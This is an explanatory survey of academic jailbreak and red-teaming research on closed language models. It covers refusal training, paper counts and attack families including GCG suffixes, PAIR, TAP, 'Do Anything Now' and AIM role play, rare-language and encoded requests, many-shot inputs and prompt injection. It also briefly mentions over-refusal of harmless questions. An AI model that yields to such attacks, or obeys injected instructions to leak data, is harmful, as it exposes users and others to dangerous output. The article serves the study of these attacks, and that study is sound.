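# Academic jailbreak and red-teaming papers against closed language models

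## What is a jailbreak paper, and what can an outside researcher reach?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. A jailbreak paper presents such inputs, or a method for producing them, and measures how often they work. University researchers have published many of these papers since 2023, many of them about closed models, of which the best known are the models behind ChatGPT. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes) private, so outsiders can reach the model only through a chat page or a paid programming interface. Some researchers think most jailbreak papers repeat what earlier ones showed, while others credit them with pushing developers towards better defences and teaching the public that a model's refusal guarantees little.

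### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, including any dangerous material it contains. According to an essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, pre-trained models have hazardous knowledge and can use it, so developers who want models that do no harm add safeguards, often in the form of refusal. Safety training is the later stage that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

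A common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a version used at Anthropic. Paid participants held open-ended conversations with a model and tried to make it behave badly. After each turn, they saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The team used those choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score harmless replies higher than harmful ones. During reinforcement learning, the language model produced replies, the preference model scored them, and training adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The preference model also had to learn about helpfulness, because a language model can be harmless by refusing everything.

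This procedure makes a refusal the likely reply to inputs that resemble the harmful ones in the training data, without anyone writing a rule that a topic is off limits. Ganguli and colleagues did not even define "harmful" for their participants. The model has only the conversation to go on, so a change of wording can change its answer, whereas a password check turns away everyone without the password however they phrase the request. The model also usually draws its reply at random from the probabilities it has learned, so the same question can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

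Models sometimes refuse harmless questions and answer dangerous ones, as one would expect of a learned tendency. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024), a survey of 129 papers, describes models that refuse harmless questions because a word in them sounds dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) shows a model that correctly refuses a dangerous question asked on its own, then uses knowledge it already had to answer the same question in detail when a jailbreak accompanies it.

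Safety training still has some value. Shen and colleagues found that Dolly, an open model, complied with about 86% of their forbidden questions without any jailbreak, whereas RLHF-trained models showed some resistance to the same questions. Ganguli and colleagues compared models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights and found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while plain models of the same sizes did not. Participants still got harmful replies from the RLHF models, however.

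### Who is attacking whom

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's safeguards. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model processes on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows those instructions instead of the user's. Lin and colleagues give the examples of a model that submits sensitive information to a malicious web address and one that returns a wrong summary. A wrong summary contains nothing forbidden, so the model's training to refuse dangerous requests may never apply. People often confuse the two kinds of attack, and the literature uses the terms loosely. Shen and colleagues, for example, list "prompt injection" among the strategies they found in users' own jailbreaks.

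Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes its purpose as adopting an adversary's mindset to identify weaknesses, and distinguishes it from traditional evaluation of a model's trustworthiness or bias. Traditional evaluation mostly measures how a model does on a fixed set of inputs, while a red team searches for the inputs on which the model does worst.

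Lin and colleagues treat red teaming as something developers typically do to their own models, which they can then retrain. Anthropic's team, for example, could choose which version of a model its participants attacked, train new versions on the results, and have the participants attack those. A university team working on a closed model can't do any of this. It attacks the finished product much as a paying customer would. If it finds a hole, it can tell the developer, publish, or both, but the repair is up to the developer. However, the university team does not answer to the company whose product it is testing.

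### What the interface exposes and what it hides

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, sorts attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker sees the model's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker also gets some limited further information, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. A white-box attacker has the weights, the architecture and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the model or its input would alter the output. Outsiders attacking a closed model normally have black-box access and occasionally grey-box access.

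With OpenAI's programming interface, for example, a caller sends a list of messages and gets a message back, according to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for programmers. The messages are mostly text, though some models take images or sound. The caller can write both the user's message and the standing instructions that a company building on the model would supply, and can ask for as many as 128 alternative replies to a single input. A short program can do all of this, so even a small university group can run an attack thousands of times.

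The same page offers an option to return the log probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the reply. These probabilities are very useful to an attacker because they can show whether a change of wording moved the model closer to answering, even when it still refuses. An automated search can use that as a guide. The option is no longer available for OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs programmers to drop requests for token probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off, and they cannot turn it off in Astra, so an attack that depends on those probabilities cannot run against it.

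Some developers have also sold fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on examples they choose, without seeing its weights. This gives outsiders unusual reach, because safety training also works by adjusting weights, and further training can undo it. This form of access is shrinking too, at least at OpenAI, which in May 2026 closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. Existing customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

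An outside researcher cannot inspect a closed model's weights or training data, or see which filters screen requests and answers. When the system behind a model's name changes, the researcher may not learn what changed. The filters matter for interpreting any result, because a missing answer is not necessarily the model's own refusal. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a separate automated check may also withhold content.

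Researchers without access to a closed model's weights and gradients can develop an attack on an openly released model, where they have both, and then try it on the closed model. An attack transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one researchers used to develop it.

### The parts of a paper

Most jailbreak papers share a design, whatever the attack. Hong and colleagues describe every result in the field as a combination of a model, an attack, a defence, a sample of requests and a judge. A researcher testing a closed model can specify all of these except the defence, part of which they have to guess because the developer does not publish all its defences.

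A jailbreak paper starts with a sample, a list of requests that the model ought to refuse. Authors often borrow an existing list. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from the main conferences and found that the set these papers reused most was AdvBench, a 2023 list of 520 harmful requests. Other teams write their own. Shen and colleagues based their questions on 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, including hate speech and malware writing.

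The attack is the method the researchers use to alter those requests before the model receives them. It may be a fixed piece of text added to every request, a rule for rewriting each one, or a second language model that keeps rewriting a request until a version works. The researchers then send the altered requests to several target models, usually from more than one developer, and collect the replies.

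A judge, which can be a rule, a person or a model, then decides which replies count as successful jailbreaks. The simplest rule counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Of the papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe), 35 used a general language model, 14 matched refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators. Many papers combined several of these methods.

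The judge's verdicts produce the number in the abstract, the attack success rate or ASR. Of the 76 papers, 66 report one. It is the number of successes divided by the number of requests tested, which Lin and colleagues write in a form equivalent to

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(Q_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of requests, $Q_i$ is the $i$-th request after the attack has altered it, and $I(Q_i)$ is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if not. Suppose a team has 50 requests. Sent plainly, 2 of them get a harmful answer. With the attack, the judge counts 30 harmful answers. The ASR is 30/50, or 60%, and the 4% on plain requests is the baseline to hold it against. Wan and colleagues define the rate over attempts instead of requests, which comes to the same thing only when every request gets exactly one attempt.

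The headline attack success rate in a paper is usually its best result, and it depends on who or what judged the responses. Shen and colleagues tested a large collection of jailbreaks and reported a rate of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the five most effective ones. A typical jailbreak from the same collection could do much worse.

### Before the academic wave

Developers came up with this design before the jailbreak papers appeared. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. When the team used reinforcement learning to train the question-writing model to draw out more offensive replies, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions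 contained the word "invisible" because the model kept repeating one line of questioning that worked. These were not yet jailbreaks in the later sense, because the chatbot was guided by a hand-written introductory text and had not been trained to refuse. The same year, Ganguli and colleagues used people instead of a question-writing model. Their 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 workers, and Anthropic released the whole collection for others to study.

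After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, its users started red teaming it themselves. They swapped jailbreaks on Reddit and on the chat platform Discord, and the most famous family was called "Do Anything Now". Shen and colleagues later gathered 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt, and often combined several kinds of deception. One Reddit forum for jailbreaks drew 12,800 members in six months. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The oldest of the five most effective jailbreaks had stayed online for more than 240 days.

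## How many of these papers are there, and why did they multiply after 2023?

Academic papers followed the users' jailbreaks within months. The largest count so far is in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They collected 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to 10 April 2026, from arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. They found all 932 through Promptfoo's *Language Model Security Database*, which summarises published research on attacking language models. In 863 of the papers, they found at least one attack that works at inference time, meaning while the model is in use and without changing its training.

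| Period | Papers | Attacks named | Attacks presented as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 |
| Second half of 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 |
| First half of 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 |
| Second half of 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 |
| First half of 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 |
| Second half of 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 |
| 2026, to 10 April | 259 | 1,752 | 357 |

The jump in the second half of 2023 is probably real, because it also shows up in a list that other people compiled. Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome-Jailbreak-on-LLMs* (2024), an index entry for a public reading list, lists 79 papers under black-box attacks. Three first appeared in the first half of 2023 and 19 in the second.

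The last row implies that researchers were writing these papers about two and a half times as fast in early 2026 as in 2025, which is harder to believe. On 9 September 2026 the database held 985 findings, only 53 more than the number of papers Iyer and colleagues had taken from it five months earlier. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team had filtered the database for attacks at inference time. Still, research can hardly have surged until April and then nearly stopped. Promptfoo publishes an entry only after a person has approved it, and warns that the date of its latest analysis does not mean it has covered all recent work. The half-yearly figures therefore partly reflect how fast the reviewers worked.

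### How the count works and what it misses

Iyer and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, instead of human readers to list every specific attack named in each of 932 papers and record whether the paper claimed that attack as its own. This gave 6,366 mentions. They merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted most of these into a catalogue of 507 types, again mainly with the language model. They added 106 of the types themselves, for attacks that seemed possible or appeared elsewhere in the security literature but that no paper in the corpus mentioned.

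Two experts checked 200 of the model's classifications and accepted 92% of them. In a separate check of 13 papers, the model invented no attacks but missed 9 of the 85 described, all of them lesser known. The team acknowledges that missing obscure attacks more often than famous ones makes the field look more repetitive than it is.

About 18% of the mentions are attacks that a paper presents as new. The other 82% includes all the earlier attacks that papers cite or use for comparison, so Iyer and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that roughly one in five newly reported attacks adds something to the catalogue. The average paper names about seven attacks and presents 1.4 of them as new. The average number presented as new has stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 since the start of 2024, so the total has grown about as fast as the number of papers.

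The database has no published formal rules for which papers it includes. To estimate how much it misses, the team checked it against the reference list of an independent survey, which contained 26 attack papers within the database's scope. The database included 8 of them. If the same proportion held everywhere, the true total would be about 3,000 papers, but 26 is a small sample, and the survey covers AI agents (models that act through tools), which the database may cover poorly. Iyer and colleagues note that papers in their corpus cite the techniques from all 18 missing papers, so the gaps affect the catalogue of attack types less than the paper count. The corpus also excludes work in languages other than English and anything that never appeared on arXiv.

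### Crowded and neglected attacks

Jailbreaks account for 316 of the 507 types, and 712 papers mention at least one. Prompt injection appears in 192 papers, extraction of private information in 55, and service disruption, which makes a model slow, expensive or useless, in 49.

Iyer and colleagues also arranged the attacks on a grid, with four rows for what the attacker wants and six columns for the kind of defence the attack gets around. The row for getting past safety training contains 74% of all types and about 84% of mentions. Most types in that row either disguise the request so that filters miss it or persuade and deceive the model. As companies connected models to tools and data, the row's share of distinct attacks fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while the share of attacks that hijack a system's tools rose from 5% to 16%.

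The field has neglected service disruption. One published attack makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stay correct. The customer pays for the extra tokens, and a judge that checks only for harmful content would not flag the attack.

Benchmarks, which are shared sets of test cases with a common scoring method, follow the same pattern. The team mapped three onto the grid: HarmBench, which tests 18 attack methods on 510 harmful behaviours, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both test prompt injection against agents. Together they cover at most 6 of the 24 cells. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) cover no additional cells. No benchmark covers any cell for service disruption or for attacks that work on a model's internals.

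The headline figure of 25% coverage is the share of cells tested. Counted by attack type, coverage is about 80%, because the benchmarks test what researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues reject this second measure because a popular attack is not necessarily a dangerous one, which is fair, but the same is true of an empty cell. The paper also states that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but its own table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two. The catalogue lists no attack type in one of those cells, the theft of information through prompt injection, although both benchmarks test for it.

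Inconsistent names also make attacks hard to count. The most cited attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG (2023), has 29 different names across 376 papers. A count based on names would include some attacks several times.

### Other counts, and the share that attack closed models

The number of papers depends heavily on which kinds are counted. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes*, a survey from August 2023, discusses 15 papers on the vulnerabilities of language models, of which 3 had passed peer review. Hong and colleagues had reviewed 272 studies by May 2026, including defences, benchmarks and datasets as well as attacks. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed papers from leading security and software engineering venues. It lists 24 papers on the security of language models and 14 on the safety of generative AI, alongside others that use language models for security work such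 as finding bugs.

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations of language models. Iyer and colleagues cite it for their claim that language-model security has more than ten thousand papers. It does not support that claim, because most of the 14,648 concern other problems, such as faulty reasoning, invented facts and bias.

None of these counts separates attacks on closed models from attacks on open ones. The reading list comes closest, with 79 black-box papers and 30 white-box papers as of December 2024. But "black-box" describes how an attack works, and researchers can run such an attack on an open model too. One of the 79, judging by its title, targets open-source models. Some white-box papers also develop an attack on an open model and then transfer it to a closed one.

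Promptfoo lists the models each paper tested. Of ten entries in its list, seven include a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude, one includes only open models and two report no models. All seven also tested an open model. Ten entries are too few to give a reliable percentage, and one of the seven is about bias and violence in robots rather than jailbreaks. But if even a third of the 712 papers that mention jailbreaks tested a closed model, that would be more than 230, so hundreds is a reasonable estimate. A better estimate would require checking which models each paper tested. The counts also mix university work with company work. For example, the reading list includes an attack that Anthropic published.

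### Why the numbers rose

Jailbreak and red-teaming papers multiplied partly because research on language models of every kind grew rapidly. Kostikova and colleagues collected almost 250,000 papers from 2022 to early 2025, most of them from arXiv and the rest from leading conferences, mainly on language processing. The share about language models rose nearly eightfold on arXiv and more than fivefold at the conferences. Papers on the models' limitations grew even faster, and by early 2025 they made up more than 30% of all language-model papers.

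Jailbreak papers seem to have multiplied faster than language-model papers overall. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of arXiv papers matching Kostikova and colleagues' language-model keywords doubled, from 13,361 to 27,700, while the number in Iyer and colleagues' corpus more than quadrupled, from 45 to 194. The comparison is only suggestive, because some of the difference could come from a database that covers older papers less well. Kostikova and colleagues do find that security took a growing share of limitations research on arXiv. The mix of topics at the conferences stayed fairly stable, so the extra growth was mostly in work that had not yet passed peer review.

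Easy access to the models is the best-supported explanation specific to jailbreaks. A separate review, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists 34 well-known attacks, 28 of which are black-box and need only the public interface. The reviewers observe that methods that rewrite whole prompts take fewer queries and less computing than methods that search token by token.

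This shows that many people could do the work, but not that they chose it because it was cheap. Xu and colleagues note that the more advanced attacks, which run long searches or use a second language model, can become expensive in computing and interface fees. GCG, the attack mentioned in more than 40% of the papers Iyer and colleagues examined, also requires a model's weights.

Shared materials made each new paper easier to write than the one before. Of the same 34 attacks, 28 have public code, so a newcomer can run earlier methods for comparison without rebuilding them. Hong and colleagues list toolkits that package many attacks behind one interface. The published experiments covered 11 attacks on 10 models for EasyJailbreak and 19 attacks on 49 models for PandaGuard. Hong and colleagues also assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 existing sources. With an existing list of requests,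 existing attacks for comparison and an automatic judge, a team needs only a new attack to produce another set of results.

The timing limits how much benchmarks can explain. AdvBench came out in 2023 with the GCG paper, but HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT followed in 2024, after the number of papers had jumped from 3 to 42 in half a year. These later benchmarks may have sustained the growth, but they cannot have started it. They may also be partly a result of it, since people tend to build benchmarks for problems that already have an audience. Nobody has compared how fast work grew on attacks with and without a benchmark, controlling for how popular each attack was beforehand.

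Another popular explanation is the fame of the models. A successful attack on ChatGPT is easier to explain to a journalist or reviewer than one on a little-known model, and it sounds more consequential. This is plausible but remains conjecture. Only 4 of the 79 black-box papers on the reading list name ChatGPT or GPT-4 in their titles, fewer than one would expect if fame were the main motive, although titles are a crude test. A better test would compare the citations and press coverage of similar attacks on famous and obscure models.

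### The wave before this one

Machine learning had already been through a boom in attack papers, about adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong. The classic case is a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of papers on the subject. His reading guide (Carlini, 2018), last updated in November 2019, put the count at more than 1,000. The list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025.

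A research group at Waseda University in Japan has since taken over Carlini's list and uses a classifier trained on his entries to pick out new papers, according to the university's *New pages*. The group had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026. The older literature is therefore more than ten times the size of Iyer and colleagues' corpus, and one year's additions are about three times as large as that corpus. The two overlap, however, because the newer list also includes jailbreaks and prompt injections, along with attacks on malware detectors, self-driving cars and much else.

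The older wave grew as researchers published methods for making classifiers robust and others published attacks that broke them. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, recounts how he and three colleagues spent two months breaking thirteen defences, two years after he and two others had examined the defences at a single conference. Jailbreak research has less of this back-and-forth among academics. Xu and colleagues find far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, and suggest that attacks are easier to devise because an attacker needs only one way through. Researchers who attack closed models also don't need an academic defence to break, because developers keep releasing new models.

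Some researchers have worked in both fields. Carlini has published on image classifiers, and a 2023 paper he co-wrote, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tests language models with the older field's idea of a worst-case input. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced GCG, the most cited of the newer attacks. Florian Tramèr worked with him on the thirteen broken defences and the 2023 paper, and later worked on the benchmark JailbreakBench. Nobody has traced authors systematically, so it is unknown whether a large part of the older field moved with them. That field was still adding more than 200 papers a month in August 2026.

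The earlier boom also weakens the argument that researchers turned to jailbreaks because closed weights left them nothing else to do. Researchers working on image classifiers could train their own models and inspect every weight, and they still wrote thousands of attack papers. Open language models were available throughout the jailbreak boom, and the closed-model papers in Promptfoo's entries tested those too. Closed weights explain why attacks on the most capable models so often consist of rewriting prompts, but not why so many people wanted to attack models in the first place. In both cases, researchers may have been drawn mostly by a task that a small team can finish in months and that produces a score to compare with other people's, though that too is a guess.

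### An established field

In 2023 the subject was new enough that most of its papers had yet to pass peer review. Three years later the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, accepted Xu and colleagues' review. Its programme committee described the work in a note as "a valuable step forward in an established field", but the phrase appears under a standard heading for scientific contributions and reads more like a category on a form than a considered verdict on jailbreak research. The symposium also accepted a second review, on the separate filters that companies and researchers put around language models, which is stronger evidence that the field is established. Conferences accept reviews of this kind when a field has produced too many papers for its own researchers to follow.

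## What weaknesses did the papers find?

Most of the weaknesses reported in these hundreds of papers fit one of two explanations proposed in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023): competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. The model has also learned to avoid both of those, so it may answer the harmful request instead. If this explanation is right, removing the part of the prompt that creates the conflict should make the attack fail.

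Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training uses fewer examples than pre-training and covers far fewer kinds of text. A model learns to read rare languages, codes and odd formats during pre-training, so it can understand some requests that it never learned to refuse. If this explanation is right, a model will gain new weaknesses as it learns to read new kinds of input, unless its safety training covers them too.

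Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 30 methods (including controls) and 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red teaming. They labelled the replies by hand. With no attack, GPT-4 complied with 3% of requests and Claude with none. An attack whose instructions made a refusal hard to phrase worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4, and on none when the team reversed the instructions. The strongest attacks combined several simple ones, and the best of these succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model.

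The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests written in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 usually could not understand them, but GPT-4 could, and it complied with 34% of the harmful ones. The more capable model therefore had a weakness that the less capable one lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not solve either problem on their own. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter has to decode a message before it can flag it.

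These tests are good evidence for the two explanations because the results could have contradicted either one. The explanations are less useful for predicting which attack will work on which model. The best role-play attack succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4, but none worked on Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Claude even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Many attacks exploit both weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood, though it refined the two explanations rather than replacing them.

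### Suffixes that transfer from open models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the most cited attack in the field. GCG uses the gradients of open models to search for a suffix, an often meaningless string of text that makes a model likely to comply with the request before it. The paper showed that an automated search could find jailbreaks, and that some of them also worked on closed models that were not used in the search.

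The team searched for suffixes using 25 harmful requests and up to four open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests, with these success rates:

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| With one suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
| With several suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

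People usually repeat the figures in the last row, where the scoring favors the attack. A request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 also had eight chances to produce a harmful answer each time. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. Even a single suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from under 2% to almost half, and the general press reported the result.

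Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes worked so well on GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the attack transferred because the models were related, and there is less reason to expect it to work on models in general.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this more widely. They repeated the search with the same combinations of open models, made three suffixes for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. They measured the gain over each model's success rate without a suffix. Transfer was inconsistent. On three models trained with RLHF or a similar method, the average gain was zero. Suffixes developed on one size of Llama 2 did not even work on another size.

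Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to break. One of them gave harmful answers to only about 2% of plain requests across five benchmarks, yet it was highly vulnerable to suffixes. A model that seems safe when asked harmful questions directly may therefore still be easy to attack. The type of training doesn't fully explain which models resist transfer, however. GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF, yet Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

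*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result from a retest. Suffixes that had worked on Vicuna succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and never on two versions of Claude. The retest used a newer version of GPT-4 than the original paper did, and OpenAI may have trained it against such suffixes or added a filter. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, so Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models.

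The dispute is partly about the word "universal", which can mean that a suffix works on many requests or that it works on many models. Meade and colleagues confirmed that suffixes that broke the easier models also worked on requests that were not used in the search. They did not deny that some suffixes work across models, but they rejected the claim that the method reliably produces them. The 2023 paper therefore still shows that an attack can transfer to a closed model, but its success rates apply only to the models tested at that time.

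### Attacks written by another model

A second group of automated attacks needs only the public interface. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, in which one language model writes an attack in readable language, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacking model revises its attempt. PAIR made at most 90 attempts per request, compared with about 256,000 queries for GCG on an open model. It succeeded on 51% of requests to GPT-3.5, 48% to GPT-4 and 73% to Gemini, but on only 3% to an early Claude model and none to Claude 2. A successful attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

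TAP, from *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once and dropping weak ones early. Mehrotra and colleagues describe PAIR as roughly equivalent to TAP with a single line of attack. They reported 90% success on GPT-4 with about 29 queries per request, compared with 60% and about 38 queries for PAIR. When they limited TAP to one line of attack, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Both papers showed that an attacker could produce jailbreaks with few queries and no knowledge of a model's internals. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that secrecy about how a model works does not protect it from this kind of attack.

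PAIR automated the jailbreaking that ChatGPT's users already did by hand. Its attacking model uses role play and appeals to logic and authority. TAP found attacks more efficiently than PAIR but did not reveal a new weakness in the target.

### Persuasion, disguise, leaked probabilities and long inputs

Persuasion and role-play attacks need only a chat window. They showed that a model's willingness to answer depends on the story around a request as well as its content. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of popular role-play jailbreaks to competing objectives, because the prompts contain many instructions that discourage refusal. A developer can train a model to recognise a widely shared jailbreak, as the results for Claude v1.3 suggest, but it is harder to prepare a model for arguments that a person or another model adapts to each request.

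Attacks that use rare languages or encodings also need only chat access. They showed that a model may refuse a dangerous request in plain English but answer the same request when it is translated or encoded. This was the clearest case of mismatched generalisation, although some early rare-language results were inflated.

Other attacks use the token probabilities that some programming interfaces expose. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used these probabilities to search for suffixes that jailbreak a model, without needing its weights. The attack exploited weaknesses in both the interface and the model.

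Attacks that use long inputs or many conversational turns require only a model that accepts enough text. In 2023, Wei and colleagues listed attacks over several turns as an open question. The following year, Anthropic researchers showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that a very long input could override safety training, because models pick up patterns from the text in the input. Developers had made this possible by letting models read much longer inputs. PAIR and TAP also make repeated attempts, but they do not belong in this group because each attempt starts a new conversation with the target.

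### The families under one test

The success rates above come from different requests, judges and model versions, so they are weak evidence of which family of attacks is strongest. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 attacks under one protocol, covering nine models, 160 forbidden questions in 16 categories and eight defences. An earlier version, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), gives results for eight models, three of them closed. The table below shows selected success rates for those three and for Llama 3.1, the newest of the open models. LAA, in the last row, is the attack by Andriushchenko and his co-authors.

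| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 38% | 47% | 39% |
| Role play shared by users (AIM) | 99% | 62% | 88% | 0% |
| Rare language (Zulu) | 79% | 76% | 1% | 21% |
| Encoded text | 14% | 49% | 1% | 1% |
| Request broken into pieces (DrAttack) | 80% | 79% | 73% | 32% |
| PAIR | 62% | 80% | 78% | 41% |
| TAP | 81% | 71% | 74% | 43% |
| LAA | 100% | 74% | 85% | 55% |

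The rates in the first row are high because many of the questions are ones that models normally answer, even though they break a company's usage policy. With no attack, the models answered 86% of the questions about political activities but only 8% of those about terrorism. On Llama 3.1, PAIR's 41% is barely above the 39% for plain questions, and the average across all the attacks the team tried was only 26%. An attack can backfire by making an acceptable question look suspicious or by making it unreadable.

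The role-play row shows how quickly a fixed prompt can stop working. AIM, one of the most popular jailbreaks shared online, worked almost every time on GPT-3.5 and never on Llama 3.1. In the rows for Zulu and encoded text, the attacks worked best on OpenAI's models. Chu and colleagues attribute this to those models' greater ability to read unusual input, which is what mismatched generalisation predicts. DrAttack also disguises a request, but it keeps the pieces in ordinary language, and it worked on all three closed models.

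TAP only slightly outperformed PAIR in this comparison, averaging 64% across the eight models to PAIR's 61%, and PAIR did better on GPT-4. A reader of the original TAP paper would expect a much larger gap, although the two papers measured different things because Mehrotra and colleagues also counted queries.

LAA had the highest average, 85%, but its success on OpenAI's models does not seem to have depended on their token probabilities. Attacks developed on Vicuna worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 71% on GPT-4, almost as often as attacks developed directly on those models. On Llama 2, the rate fell from 88% for direct attacks to 21% for transferred ones. LAA starts with a hand-written template and then searches for a suffix, and the template probably accounted for most of its success on the GPT models. If so, hiding the probabilities would not have protected them much.

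In the same transfer test, GCG suffixes found on Vicuna succeeded on 44% of questions to GPT-3.5, exactly the rate with no attack, and did worse than plain questions on Llama 3 and 3.1. The method differed from the 2023 experiment because Chu and colleagues made a separate suffix for each question, while Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and several models at once. GCG was also the slowest attack the team timed, taking about 36 hours for the full set of questions.

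Attacks that often succeeded against undefended models did not always get past defences. Chu and colleagues found that no defence stopped every attack, but even lightweight defences completely blocked LAA and two other high-scoring attacks that search for variations on an existing jailbreak, because the resulting prompts resemble one another.

### New failures and variants

The papers found far fewer kinds of weakness than attacks. In Iyer and colleagues' catalogue, the main ways around safety training are disguise and persuasion. Disguise corresponds roughly to mismatched generalisation and persuasion to competing objectives, both of which *Jailbroken* had described by July 2023.

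The encoding and rare-language attacks revealed a new kind of failure, in which models could read text in forms that their refusals did not cover. GCG's new finding was that an automated search could produce working jailbreaks and that some would transfer to other models, although Zou and colleagues acknowledge that each part of their method had existed in a similar form. The attacks using leaked probabilities and very long inputs were also new, since each exploited a product feature. PAIR made it possible to automate known forms of persuasion using few resources.

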